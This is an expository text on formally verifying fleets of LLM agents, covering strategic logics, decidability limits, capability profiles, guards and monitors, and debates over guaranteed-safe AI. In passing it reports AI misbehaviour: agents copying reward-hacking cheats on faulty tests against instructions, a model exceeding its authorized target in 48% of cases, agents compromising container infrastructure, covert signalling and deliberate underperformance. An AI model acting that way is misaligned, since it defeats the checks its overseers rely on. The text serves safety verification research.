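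A cutoff can arise, for example, when identical workers share a lock and each worker checks that the lock is free before taking it in a separate step. If two of 10,000 workers ever hold the lock at once, both must have found it free. The same run is possible without the other 9,998 workers, because they can affect the pair only by keeping the lock busy. A verifier who rules out this fault for two workers has therefore ruled it out for any larger number.

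This argument fails if workers can help each other. If deleting the backups requires approval from three different workers, a system with two workers is safe, but adding a third may make it unsafe. A cutoff proof therefore has to consider how the agents interact. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) notes that most cutoff methods need tuning for each class of systems. It reports no known cutoffs for its own examples, which include the muddy children puzzle with any number of children, and uses a different method.

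*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists other routes to decidability. One is to use an abstraction, which might, for example, record only how many agents are in each state. Another applies to *well-structured* systems, whose states have an ordering that lets a search over infinitely many states terminate.

There are three obstacles to applying these methods to a fleet of 10,000 LLM agents. The methods require the agents to be copies of a few finite types, but each LLM agent soon has a long history that no other agent shares. Someone must also prove that a cutoff exists for the way the agents interact. Finally, the logic of Kouvaros and Lomuscio can express what happens over time and what the agents know, but not what a coalition can force.

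### Random choices and probabilities

An LLM usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. A verifier checking for guarantees can ignore the probabilities and account for every possible outcome. But an operator may want to know whether two workers can delete the backups with a probability of at least 90%, and answering that requires a model that includes the probabilities.

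The standard model for teams is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. In each round, every agent receives a private observation and picks an action. The current state and the joint action determine the team's reward and the probabilities of the next state and observations. The problem is to decide whether the team has a joint strategy whose expected total reward reaches a given threshold. If the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward is the probability of success.

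*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2002) proves that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents when the number of rounds is fixed and no larger than the number of states. An algorithm can guess a joint strategy and compute its expected reward, but the strategy may be exponentially long. An agent with ten possible observations per round can receive 10²⁰ different sequences in 20 rounds, and a strategy must list an action for each.

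The hardness proof uses a tiling puzzle like the one behind the result for ATL-SA. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and tells each agent only one of them. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team fails if the two tiles clash. A single agent that knew both squares could choose two tiles that fit together, but separate agents can succeed every time only if they both follow one correct tiling of the whole grid, so they have to solve the puzzle.

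Without a limit on the number of rounds, one agent is enough for undecidability. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* that no algorithm can decide whether an agent with partial observation has a plan that reaches its goal with a probability above a given threshold. This holds even if the agent observes nothing and carries out a fixed list of actions. The success probability of each list is easy to compute, but there are infinitely many lists, and a longer one may always do slightly better.

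Small coalitions therefore lose the advantage of decidability when the question is about probabilities. An algorithm can decide whether *logs* alone can guarantee that the backups disappear, but no algorithm can decide, for every finite model, whether *logs* alone can delete them with a probability above 90% when *logs* has unlimited time to act.

Verifiers can avoid undecidability by restricting the agents' memory. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) uses a probabilistic version of ATL and considers only memoryless strategies with imperfect information. This restriction suits a controller that reacts to its current readings better than it suits an agent that keeps notes.

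### What verifiers have checked so far

Researchers have begun to model-check systems of LLM agents, mostly to check what can happen in them. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes a coordination protocol for a team of three to seven agents. The protocol specifies who may send which messages to whom, which locks protect shared resources, and what each agent does step by step. Where an agent has to make a judgment, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for revisions, the protocol lists the options.

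A model checker then explores every option and every order in which the agents might act. It looks for four kinds of fault:

- no agent can continue (a deadlock);
- two agents hold the same lock;
- an agent finishes without releasing a lock;
- all agents finish but leave a message unread.

If the model checker finds a fault, the LLM receives the run that led to it and repairs the protocol. In one common fault, a coordinating agent stops after the expected number of messages, but a worker whose tool call failed sends one more.

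Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks, including software builds and drug discovery. The first version of the protocol passed in 30 of them, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. The largest model had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

These checks are decidable because they have the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬*fault*. They treat each agent's judgment as an arbitrary choice, so what the agent knows doesn't matter. The results don't show which faults a group of agents could bring about on purpose, although nobody in the model can cause a fault that never occurs in it.

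The model leaves out the content of the work and what the agents do with their other tools. A protocol could pass every check while an agent that follows it deletes the backups. Xia and colleagues also limit how many messages may wait in each channel, three by default, and they don't check that the agents ever finish.

The real agents can also depart from the model, because the runtime monitor blocks any message or lock that the protocol doesn't include but doesn't enforce the order of steps. With the stronger of two tested AI models, 8.8% of monitored runs still deadlocked or kept running without making progress. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, this happened in 14.1% of runs with verified protocols and 31.1% with unverified ones.

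Stricter control brought the agents closer to the verified protocol but made them less useful. When a program handled all locks and messages for the agents, the failure rate fell to 4.5%. But the agents met all their objectives in only 44.7% of runs, compared with 81.5% under the lighter monitor, because the program couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found two studies of multi-agent verification, and neither uses ATL. One combines several manufacturing robots into a single automaton. The other treats the LLM as a source of arbitrary choices inside one finite-state machine. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise reports no known earlier work that uses model checking with temporal or strategic logics to test whether LLM agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its software checks individual messages as the agents send them, which is faster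 than model checking but doesn't cover every possible run.

Work on single agents measures what they do rather than what they could do. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) prompts an LLM with a description of each state to get an action, and builds only the states that these actions can reach. A model checker then computes the exact probability of breaking a safety rule. The LLM's answers fix the strategy, so the checker doesn't have to search for one. But the LLM is given only the current state, unlike a worker agent with a long conversation history.

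*ProbGuard* (2025) builds its model from an agent's past runs. Experts choose the facts that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on, and the method estimates how likely the agent is to move from one combination of facts to another. In a household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on with an estimated probability of 31/184, or about 17%. Dantas and colleagues report that the method reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in one study of household agents. The estimates are based on past behaviour, so they could be wrong if the agent chose to behave differently.

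### Conditions met, nearly met and not met

The table applies to Anthropic's fleet of a lead and subagents, with the tools of the backup example.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason, or the change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of one | Met for one monitor | Two workers with private tool results don't qualify |
| Fixed number of agents | Met for up to 25 subagents | Workflows and agent teams can exceed any number chosen in advance |
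| Guarantees instead of probabilities | Met if the verifier asks about every outcome | With a probability threshold and unlimited time, even one agent is too many |
| Fixed number of moves | Nearly met | A budget limits one session, but files connect it to later ones |
| Bounded memory | Nearly met | The context window is finite but too large to enumerate, and files extend it |
| Pooled observations | Nearly met | Workers report to the lead, but selectively and late |
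| Ordered observations | Not met | Each worker's tool results would have to reach every agent above it in the order |
| A-cast system | Not met | Outside information would have to reach all members of the coalition or none |
| Public actions | Not met | Every agent would have to see all tool calls and their results at once |
| Moves in rounds | Not met | The agents would have to wait for one another after every call |

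## Whether an AI agent's capabilities can be listed

The verdicts on Anthropic's fleet relied on the assumption that a verifier knows which actions each worker can take. CapATL, ATL-SA and CapATEL require only a finite list of capability profiles that includes every agent's true profile. These profiles work well for capabilities that belong to the agent itself, are either present or absent, and stay the same until the game ends. The capabilities of today's AI agents often don't meet these conditions, although a verifier can avoid some of these mismatches by choosing carefully what to count as an action.

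### One model, many scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, connects AI models to the games through a *harness*. This software shows the model the game's state, carries out the model's moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

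| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model therefore scored from 17.5% to 99.9%, and in the Standard harness it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also required the adapter.

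Such gaps can come from the harness, the software that runs the model, as an earlier experiment shows. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had done badly in the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed a sixth as much output.

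The model had the same moves available in both harnesses. Only what it could remember differed, as in the button game when agent 2 played with and without memory.

A test score describes a model together with its harness, tools and memory. ARC Prize reasonably prefers a generic harness because it wants to compare models under equal conditions. But a verifier has to test the setup the fleet uses, and test again whenever the operator changes it.

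Even if testers fix an agent's setup, the agent may change it if it can run code. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The workers in Anthropic's fleet also have a sandbox, so they could build tools that no tester gave them.

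A good score on one task may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### What counts as an action

A modeller who lists the moves a game accepts can use the same profile for every model, but one who lists skills, such as "can finish level 6", needs a separate profile for each combination of model, harness and reasoning effort. The honeypot example listed skills, because "use exploit e₁₂" stands for a long series of keystrokes that only some attackers can work out.

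Listing basic moves is safer but can greatly overstate what an agent can do, because ATL counts even strategies that the agent would never find. Humans can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, so by this standard every model that can enter the moves can win them.

In July 2026, that upper bound would have been far too high for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra arrived about eight weeks later and scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, so a list of skills from July would have been out of date by September. An upper bound that looks too pessimistic to be useful can become almost exact with the next model.

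### Succeeding some of the time

A profile either contains an action or doesn't, but AI agents often succeed at a task on only some attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
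|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also depended on the type of task, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in an earlier set of OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so in ATL terms the coalition that completed those tasks included a person.

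Should a profile include a task that the agent completes 46% of the time? An agent that can try again may do much better than 46%. If two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.46)² = 1 − 0.54² ≈ 0.71.

Ten independent attempts would succeed 99.8% of the time. Cost may not rule out that many attempts, since Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

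But the attempts probably aren't independent. The 46% is an average over many tasks, and a task the agent has failed once is probably a hard one. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds at 46% of the tasks and never at the rest, so a second attempt adds nothing. If each task has its own success rate and attempts at the same task are independent, the chance of succeeding within two attempts lies between 46% and 71%. Suppose every task had a success rate of either 79% or 25%, with an average of 46%. The agent would then succeed within two attempts 64% of the time. An agent may also repeat its mistake, which lowers the figure, or learn from the failure, which raises it.

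ATL-SA can represent only the extreme case, because it draws each agent's capacity once, at the start. To represent independent attempts, it would need a new draw for each one.

Without probabilities, the modeller can include an action that may fail and let the environment decide whether it works. This is a cautious way to check that a guard can prevent harm, because the guard must cope with any attempt that succeeds. But it is nearly worthless for checking that a suspect can't force harm. The environment can make every attempt fail, so the claim comes out true even for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. To get an upper bound on what the suspect can force, the modeller has to assume that its attempts always work.

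### Changes during a run

CapATL also assumes that agents keep their capacities for the whole game. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents changed their behavior after seeing one another's work, although the models' weights stayed fixed. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy the tests and had to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

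Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when agents could see only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Had the agents gained an ability, or only become more willing to use one they already had? Vaid discusses both explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it may also supply a method, because it shows working code that passes the faulty test. Several comparisons help to separate the two:

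- Some lone agents read only one extra sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence contains no method, so this looks like a change in behaviour.
- When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author and no label, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Here the agents received a method, but no sign that anyone approved of it.
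- In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. The figure fell to 68% when one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. Both groups saw the same code, so the difference can't come from the method.

Permission seems to explain much of the effect, though the method may also have contributed in the second comparison. Even in that comparison, the code may only have given agents an idea that they were already able to carry out.

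The distinction matters when a verifier turns test results into profiles. Someone who had watched only lone agents might conclude that most of them can't cheat and leave cheating out of their profiles. But all the agents in these experiments could write files, which was enough to let them cheat. Using ATL avoids this mistake if the profiles list the right actions, because ATL covers every strategy available to an agent, however unlikely the agent is to choose it.

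Probabilities are less reliable, because ATL-SA treats agents' capacities as independent. Under that assumption, if each agent had a 7% chance of being a cheater, two given agents would both cheat only about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat, its own chance of cheating is closer to 94%, and both would cheat about 6.6% of the time. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

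An agent's abilities can also change during a run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The files persist across context windows, so an agent can do things late in a run that it couldn't do at the start. In one version, the system also replaces the model's weights six hours into a nine-hour run.

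Such a change breaks the reasoning that CapATL relies on, because new scripts or weights may let the agent take an action that its history had seemed to rule out. A modeller who foresees a particular script can treat it like a key, so that the state of the game includes whether the agent has it, and writing it is an ordinary action. This doesn't help with scripts that nobody foresaw.

### What a test can rule out

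An agent that completes a task in a test can do it at least in that setup, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different harness, a better prompt, more time or another attempt. Evaluators call the search for such improvements *elicitation*. No search covers every setup, so a test result gives a lower bound on what the agent can do. OpenAI's two settings raised one such bound from 13.3% to 38.3% without new training.

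A level-by-level search for a reachability goal has the same limitation, but it covers every strategy up to its current depth, whereas a tester sees only the few strategies the agent happened to try.

Evaluators can tighten the bound by using the best of several runs. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, from the evaluation organisation METR, did this for two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven machine-learning research tasks. It gave each model a *score@k*, the best score among k runs, and varied the time limits and the software around the models. The best run is usually more relevant than the average one to a verifier worried about a harmful action, because a single success may be enough to cause harm.

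The bound is of little use once a model reaches the top of the scale. A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 might be able to win harder games, but the score doesn't show how much harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve. Models may also do worse on a test than they could, deliberately or not.

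A result of zero is particularly easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

This is good evidence that the newer model behaves better, but not that it is unable to go beyond its target. Astra is the stronger of the two at computer use and cybersecurity. The zero result is also uncertain as a measure of behaviour, because a model that oversteps in 3% of cases still has about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 100 independent runs.

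A list of profiles drawn up from a job description contains the actions the developer had in mind, so it can miss others that the agent takes. The older model went outside its assigned scope in 48% of cases.

### One missing action

One missing action in a listed profile can invalidate a guarantee, just as a missing profile did in the honeypot example. Suppose a worker can destroy a fleet's backups either by erasing files or by sending a database a command to drop its records. A guard can lock the files or the database, but not both, because the fleet needs one of them for its work. The guard chooses after seeing the worker's first action and can't change its choice later.

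| State | Who moves | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | Worker | edit | *edited* |
| *start* | Worker | query | *queried* |
| *edited* or *queried* | Guard | lock files | *files locked* |
| *edited* or *queried* | Guard | lock database | *database locked* |
| *files locked* | Worker | drop | *deleted* |
| *database locked* | Worker | erase | *deleted* |

The worker can also wait on any of its turns, which changes nothing. Both players see the state. The modeller lists two profiles:

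- file expert: wait, edit, erase;
- database expert: wait, query, drop.

The guard has a winning strategy. If the worker edits a file, it must be a file expert, so the guard locks the files. If the worker queries the database, the guard locks the database. Either way, the worker can't use the route that stays open. So ⟨⟨*guard*⟩⟩□¬*deleted* is true in *start*, and ⟨⟨*worker*⟩⟩◇*deleted* is false.

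Now suppose a file expert can also use "drop", perhaps because another agent left a script for it in a shared folder. The worker edits a file, the guard locks the files, and the worker drops the records. If the guard had locked the database instead, the worker would have erased the files. The guard no longer has a winning strategy and the worker can force the deletion, so one missing entry has changed the truth value of both formulas.

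Until its last move, the worker looks like an ordinary file expert.

### Granting every permitted action

The modeller can avoid guessing which worker has which skill by giving the worker a single profile with every action the interface accepts: wait, edit, query, erase and drop. The monotonicity proofs showed that giving opponents extra actions can't help a coalition. So if the guard can protect the backups from this worker, it can protect them from any worker that uses the same interface.

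If each agent has one profile, ordinary ATL is enough, and the check takes polynomial time here because the guard sees the whole state. This fix doesn't help with private information, so the question about two workers with different tool results is still in the undecidable class.

The repair can cause false alarms. In the example, the guard can't protect the backups in the repaired model. But if the real workers are all either file experts or database experts, the guard's original strategy would have worked.

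The problem gets worse as the number of routes grows. Suppose there are n ways to delete the backups, and the guard can lock all but one. A guard that knew exactly which routes a worker could use would lose only to a worker that could use all of them. That is one of the 2ⁿ possible sets of routes, or one in four for two routes and one in 1,024 for ten. The repaired model raises the alarm in every case. These fractions are not probabilities, and a capable general-purpose agent is much more likely than one in 1,024 to be able to use all ten routes.

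The repair also makes some questions pointless. For example, the honeypot's defender wanted to find out which exploits its attacker knew, but the answer is already fixed if the model gives every attacker all of them.

The verifier can safely assume extra actions only for the agents under suspicion. If the guard is also an AI agent, the verifier has to credit it only with what it does reliably. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring training runs is a high score for an agent, but a guard that misses 21% of problems can't guarantee that it will catch any particular one. So it makes sense to list the guard's actions from tests, which give lower bounds, and the worker's from its interface. But passing a test many times doesn't prove that the guard will never fail.

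### Enforcing the list

The interface gives an upper bound only if software refuses every action that isn't on it. The developer chooses what goes on such a list and doesn't need to estimate what the agent can do. If the operator in the example removes "drop" from the interface, the guard can always lock the files, and the backups are safe from every worker, including one that runs on next year's model. This makes the workers less useful, since a person must now delete old database records.

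A written rule doesn't have the same effect. The agents in Vaid's experiments had instructions not to cheat, but the software accepted whatever code they wrote.

Those agents also show how much a short list of tools can leave unspecified. They had only five tools, which let them list files, read a file, write a file, run the visible tests and submit their work. Each agent could make at most 20 calls. The list was complete, but the agents could still cheat, because "write a file" covers every program that fits in a file. A file of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 100 symbols, can have 10²⁰⁰⁰ different contents.

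"Write a file" therefore doesn't determine a single next state, which the model requires of every action. The modeller can treat each possible content as a separate action, which is unworkable, or let the environment choose the effect from a list. The second option is workable but needs a complete list of effects, so the transition function may still omit some effects even though enforcement has made the list of actions complete.

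How serious this is depends on what the actions affect. The ARC-AGI-3 games accept a few moves and follow fixed rules that their designers know, so a modeller could in principle write down the effect of every move. By contrast, if agents have a tool that sends requests to websites, the operator can restrict them to sending requests, but the effect of each request depends on software that belongs to someone else. Several agents' permitted actions can also combine to do something that none of the agents could do alone, as when *tickets* saves a password that *logs* then uses.

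The operator can get a firmer result by putting the restriction on the thing that needs protection. If the backup server itself rejects every request to delete a backup less than 30 days old, the modeller doesn't need to know what the workers' programs do. The model only has to describe the server's software correctly.

That software can have faults too. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are isolated environments that developers use to limit what agents can reach. If agents can break the software that enforces a list of actions, they can take actions that aren't on the list. A verifier can have people or other agents attack that software, but failed attacks again give only a lower bound on what a stronger agent could do.

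## What undecidability does and does not imply for AI assurance

Even if a developer had a complete list of each worker's actions, and software that enforced it without fault, the question of what *logs* and *tickets* can do together would still belong to an undecidable class. Some people would conclude that verification is hopeless. Others would reply that the theorem doesn't matter because real computers are finite, or that developers should just build fleets that an algorithm can check.

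### "The problem is undecidable, so nobody can verify a fleet"

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a group of agents in a fleet can force is an undecidable question.
2. No algorithm answers an undecidable question correctly in every case.
3. Therefore, nobody can verify a fleet.

A well-known undecidability argument concerns a single AI system. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a checker that reports whether running any given program on a given input would harm people. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, one could write a program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. This program is harmful exactly when T halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises this result to show that no algorithm can decide, for every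 program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) likewise argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader claim that people can't fully control advanced AI.

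The undecidability of the general problem doesn't imply that a particular fleet can't be verified. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The assumption also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If a machine will run any program it receives, including a harmful one, the verifier already knows that it isn't safe on every input, though no algorithm can sort all the inputs into safe and harmful ones.

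A checker that may answer "unknown" can avoid mistakes even when the problem is undecidable. It can limit its approvals to systems it can prove safe, though it will then turn away some that are in fact safe. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but that limit doesn't apply to such a checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues also reject restricting AI to a checkable class, because they expect a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. This objection is about usefulness, which computability theory doesn't settle.

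### Machines that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI that always halts. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

Given a *judge function* that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable, a verifier could in principle test every input to a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations, because such a network always halts. If the inputs have L bits, there are 2^L of them to test. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default.

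Loops can break this guarantee, because an agent that calls a model repeatedly until some condition holds may never stop. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state. They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it.

This remedy helps with a fleet only if the counter covers the fleet as a whole. In Dima and Ţiplea's game, the model is finite, no agent runs arbitrary code, and the program that picks an agent's next action always halts. The problem is undecidable because the agents observe different things and the game never ends. Making every worker finish every call doesn't change either of these conditions, but limiting the fleet's total number of moves makes the problem decidable.

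A filter that checks each output separately has a similar weakness. It might accept a note in which *tickets* saves a password, and later accept a request from *logs* that contains the password. The filter can catch the plan only if it checks both outputs together, so it has to monitor the whole fleet.

CSER's advice to study particular programs also applies only partly here. If the verifier knows the workers' programs and each uses a fixed amount of memory, an algorithm can check what the fleet will do. An ATL formula describes what the workers could do with any programs at all, and checking it can be hard even if their actual programs are simple.

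### "Real computers are finite, so undecidability is irrelevant"

Melo and colleagues discuss this argument as an objection to their own proof:

1. A real fleet has finite memory, so it has finitely many states.
2. An algorithm can check a finite system by going through its states.
3. Therefore, undecidability doesn't matter in practice.

The model in the ATL theorem is already finite, and only the agents' memory of the past is unlimited. The first premise therefore helps if the verifier can set a memory limit that covers every place where the agents keep notes. Knowing only that some limit exists isn't enough, as Vester showed for finite-memory strategies.

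The second premise is true, but going through the states can take far too long. Melo and colleagues point out that a computer with M bits of memory has 2^M states, and argue that checking it takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to check it. For some questions, though, the checking computer needs only about twice the memory. For example, to find out whether a machine that receives no input ever reaches a bad state, the checking computer can simulate the machine and count the steps. It can stop after 2^M steps, because by then the machine must have repeated a state.

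The real obstacle is the time that checking takes. With a memory of 300 bits, or less than 38 bytes, the number of states to check could reach 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems that need around 2⁸⁰ steps to check. A million processors, each performing a billion steps per second, would still need about 38 years to complete that many steps.

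There may also be no algorithm that can settle claims about all computers, even though each computer is finite. Gumbau Mezquita appeals to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. An algorithm can check any one structure, but there are infinitely many. A developer who wants a single certificate for fleets of every size may face the same difficulty.

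Unlimited memory is therefore a modelling choice, and it can be a good one, because a proof that a coalition can't force harm with perfect recall also covers every smaller memory. The proof remains valid when the operator buys more storage or switches to a model with a longer context window, as long as nothing else in the formal model changes. Those upgrades could invalidate a proof that assumes a memory limit.

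### "Build the fleet so that an algorithm can check it"

Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, considers the halting problem beside the point. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he writes that engineers don't need to verify general software because they can design their systems for verification. Applied to fleets, the argument is:

1. The problem is decidable under certain conditions on what agents observe or remember.
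2. The developer controls what the agents observe and remember.
3. Therefore, the developer can build a fleet that an algorithm can check.

This argument holds if its second premise is true. But even a decidable check can take too long, as the running times for public actions and ordered information showed.

Sharing information can also make the fleet more dangerous. If the developer shows every tool result to every worker, *logs* learns both where the backups are and what the password is, so it no longer needs help from *tickets*. For agents under suspicion, it is better to keep information separate in the real fleet and check a model in which they pool their observations. Agents that see more can do at least as much as before, so this model gives an upper bound on what the real agents can do. Real sharing is better suited to guards, such as a pair of monitors, because it can only increase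 what they can do.

Making actions public would also reduce privacy. If every worker could read every customer's ticket, an attacker who took over one worker could read them all. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could help an operator convince outsiders that a fleet had passed a check, but they wouldn't satisfy the public-actions condition, because the agents still wouldn't see one another's actions.

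Making the agents move in rounds slows them down. Suppose each of 25 workers makes calls that usually take one second, but one call in 20 takes a minute. A worker that doesn't wait for the others averages about 4 seconds per call. In a round, every worker waits for the slowest call. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the 25 calls is slow, so the average round takes about 44 seconds and the fleet runs at about an eleventh of its former speed.

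Finally, the check covers only the channels in the model. A worker might pass on information through the timing of its calls or the size of a file. Pooling the workers' observations in the model accounts for secret signals between them, but not for effects on the outside world. One reply to Omohundro describes a program whose ordinary-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, a modeller would need to know that server's code, including its faults.

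### Whether anyone can build a faithful model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research programme for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

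The corresponding parts in ATL model checking are the concurrent game structure, the formula and the model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat people much as ATL treats opponents. The world model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to cover all of them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this still requires someone to show that the world model matches the world. He adds that AI models with billions of parameters are far too large for formal tools. Size is less of a problem for ATL because it models the workers as free to choose any available action, so their parameters aren't needed.

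Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software. The proofs didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

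Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and offer several replies. One is to include the model's own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The guarantee is therefore more reliable over short horizons, but someone still has to justify the value of ε.

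They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model has to be accurate only for the plan it uses, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. They reply, fairly, that all safety methods rest on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that others can challenge them, but they may still be false.

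Nora Ammann, who now directs a British programme based on these ideas, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her main answer is *sound overapproximation*, in which a model can be correct without being exact, for example by putting a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, which is that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

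In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that such approximations can be both sound and informative. Another critic asks how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

A fleet contains problems of both kinds. A model that lets customers write anything and websites respond in any way is sound, but a guard in that model may be unable to guarantee anything about the outside world. Protecting a backup server is more promising, because every deletion must go through one program whose rules the operator knows.

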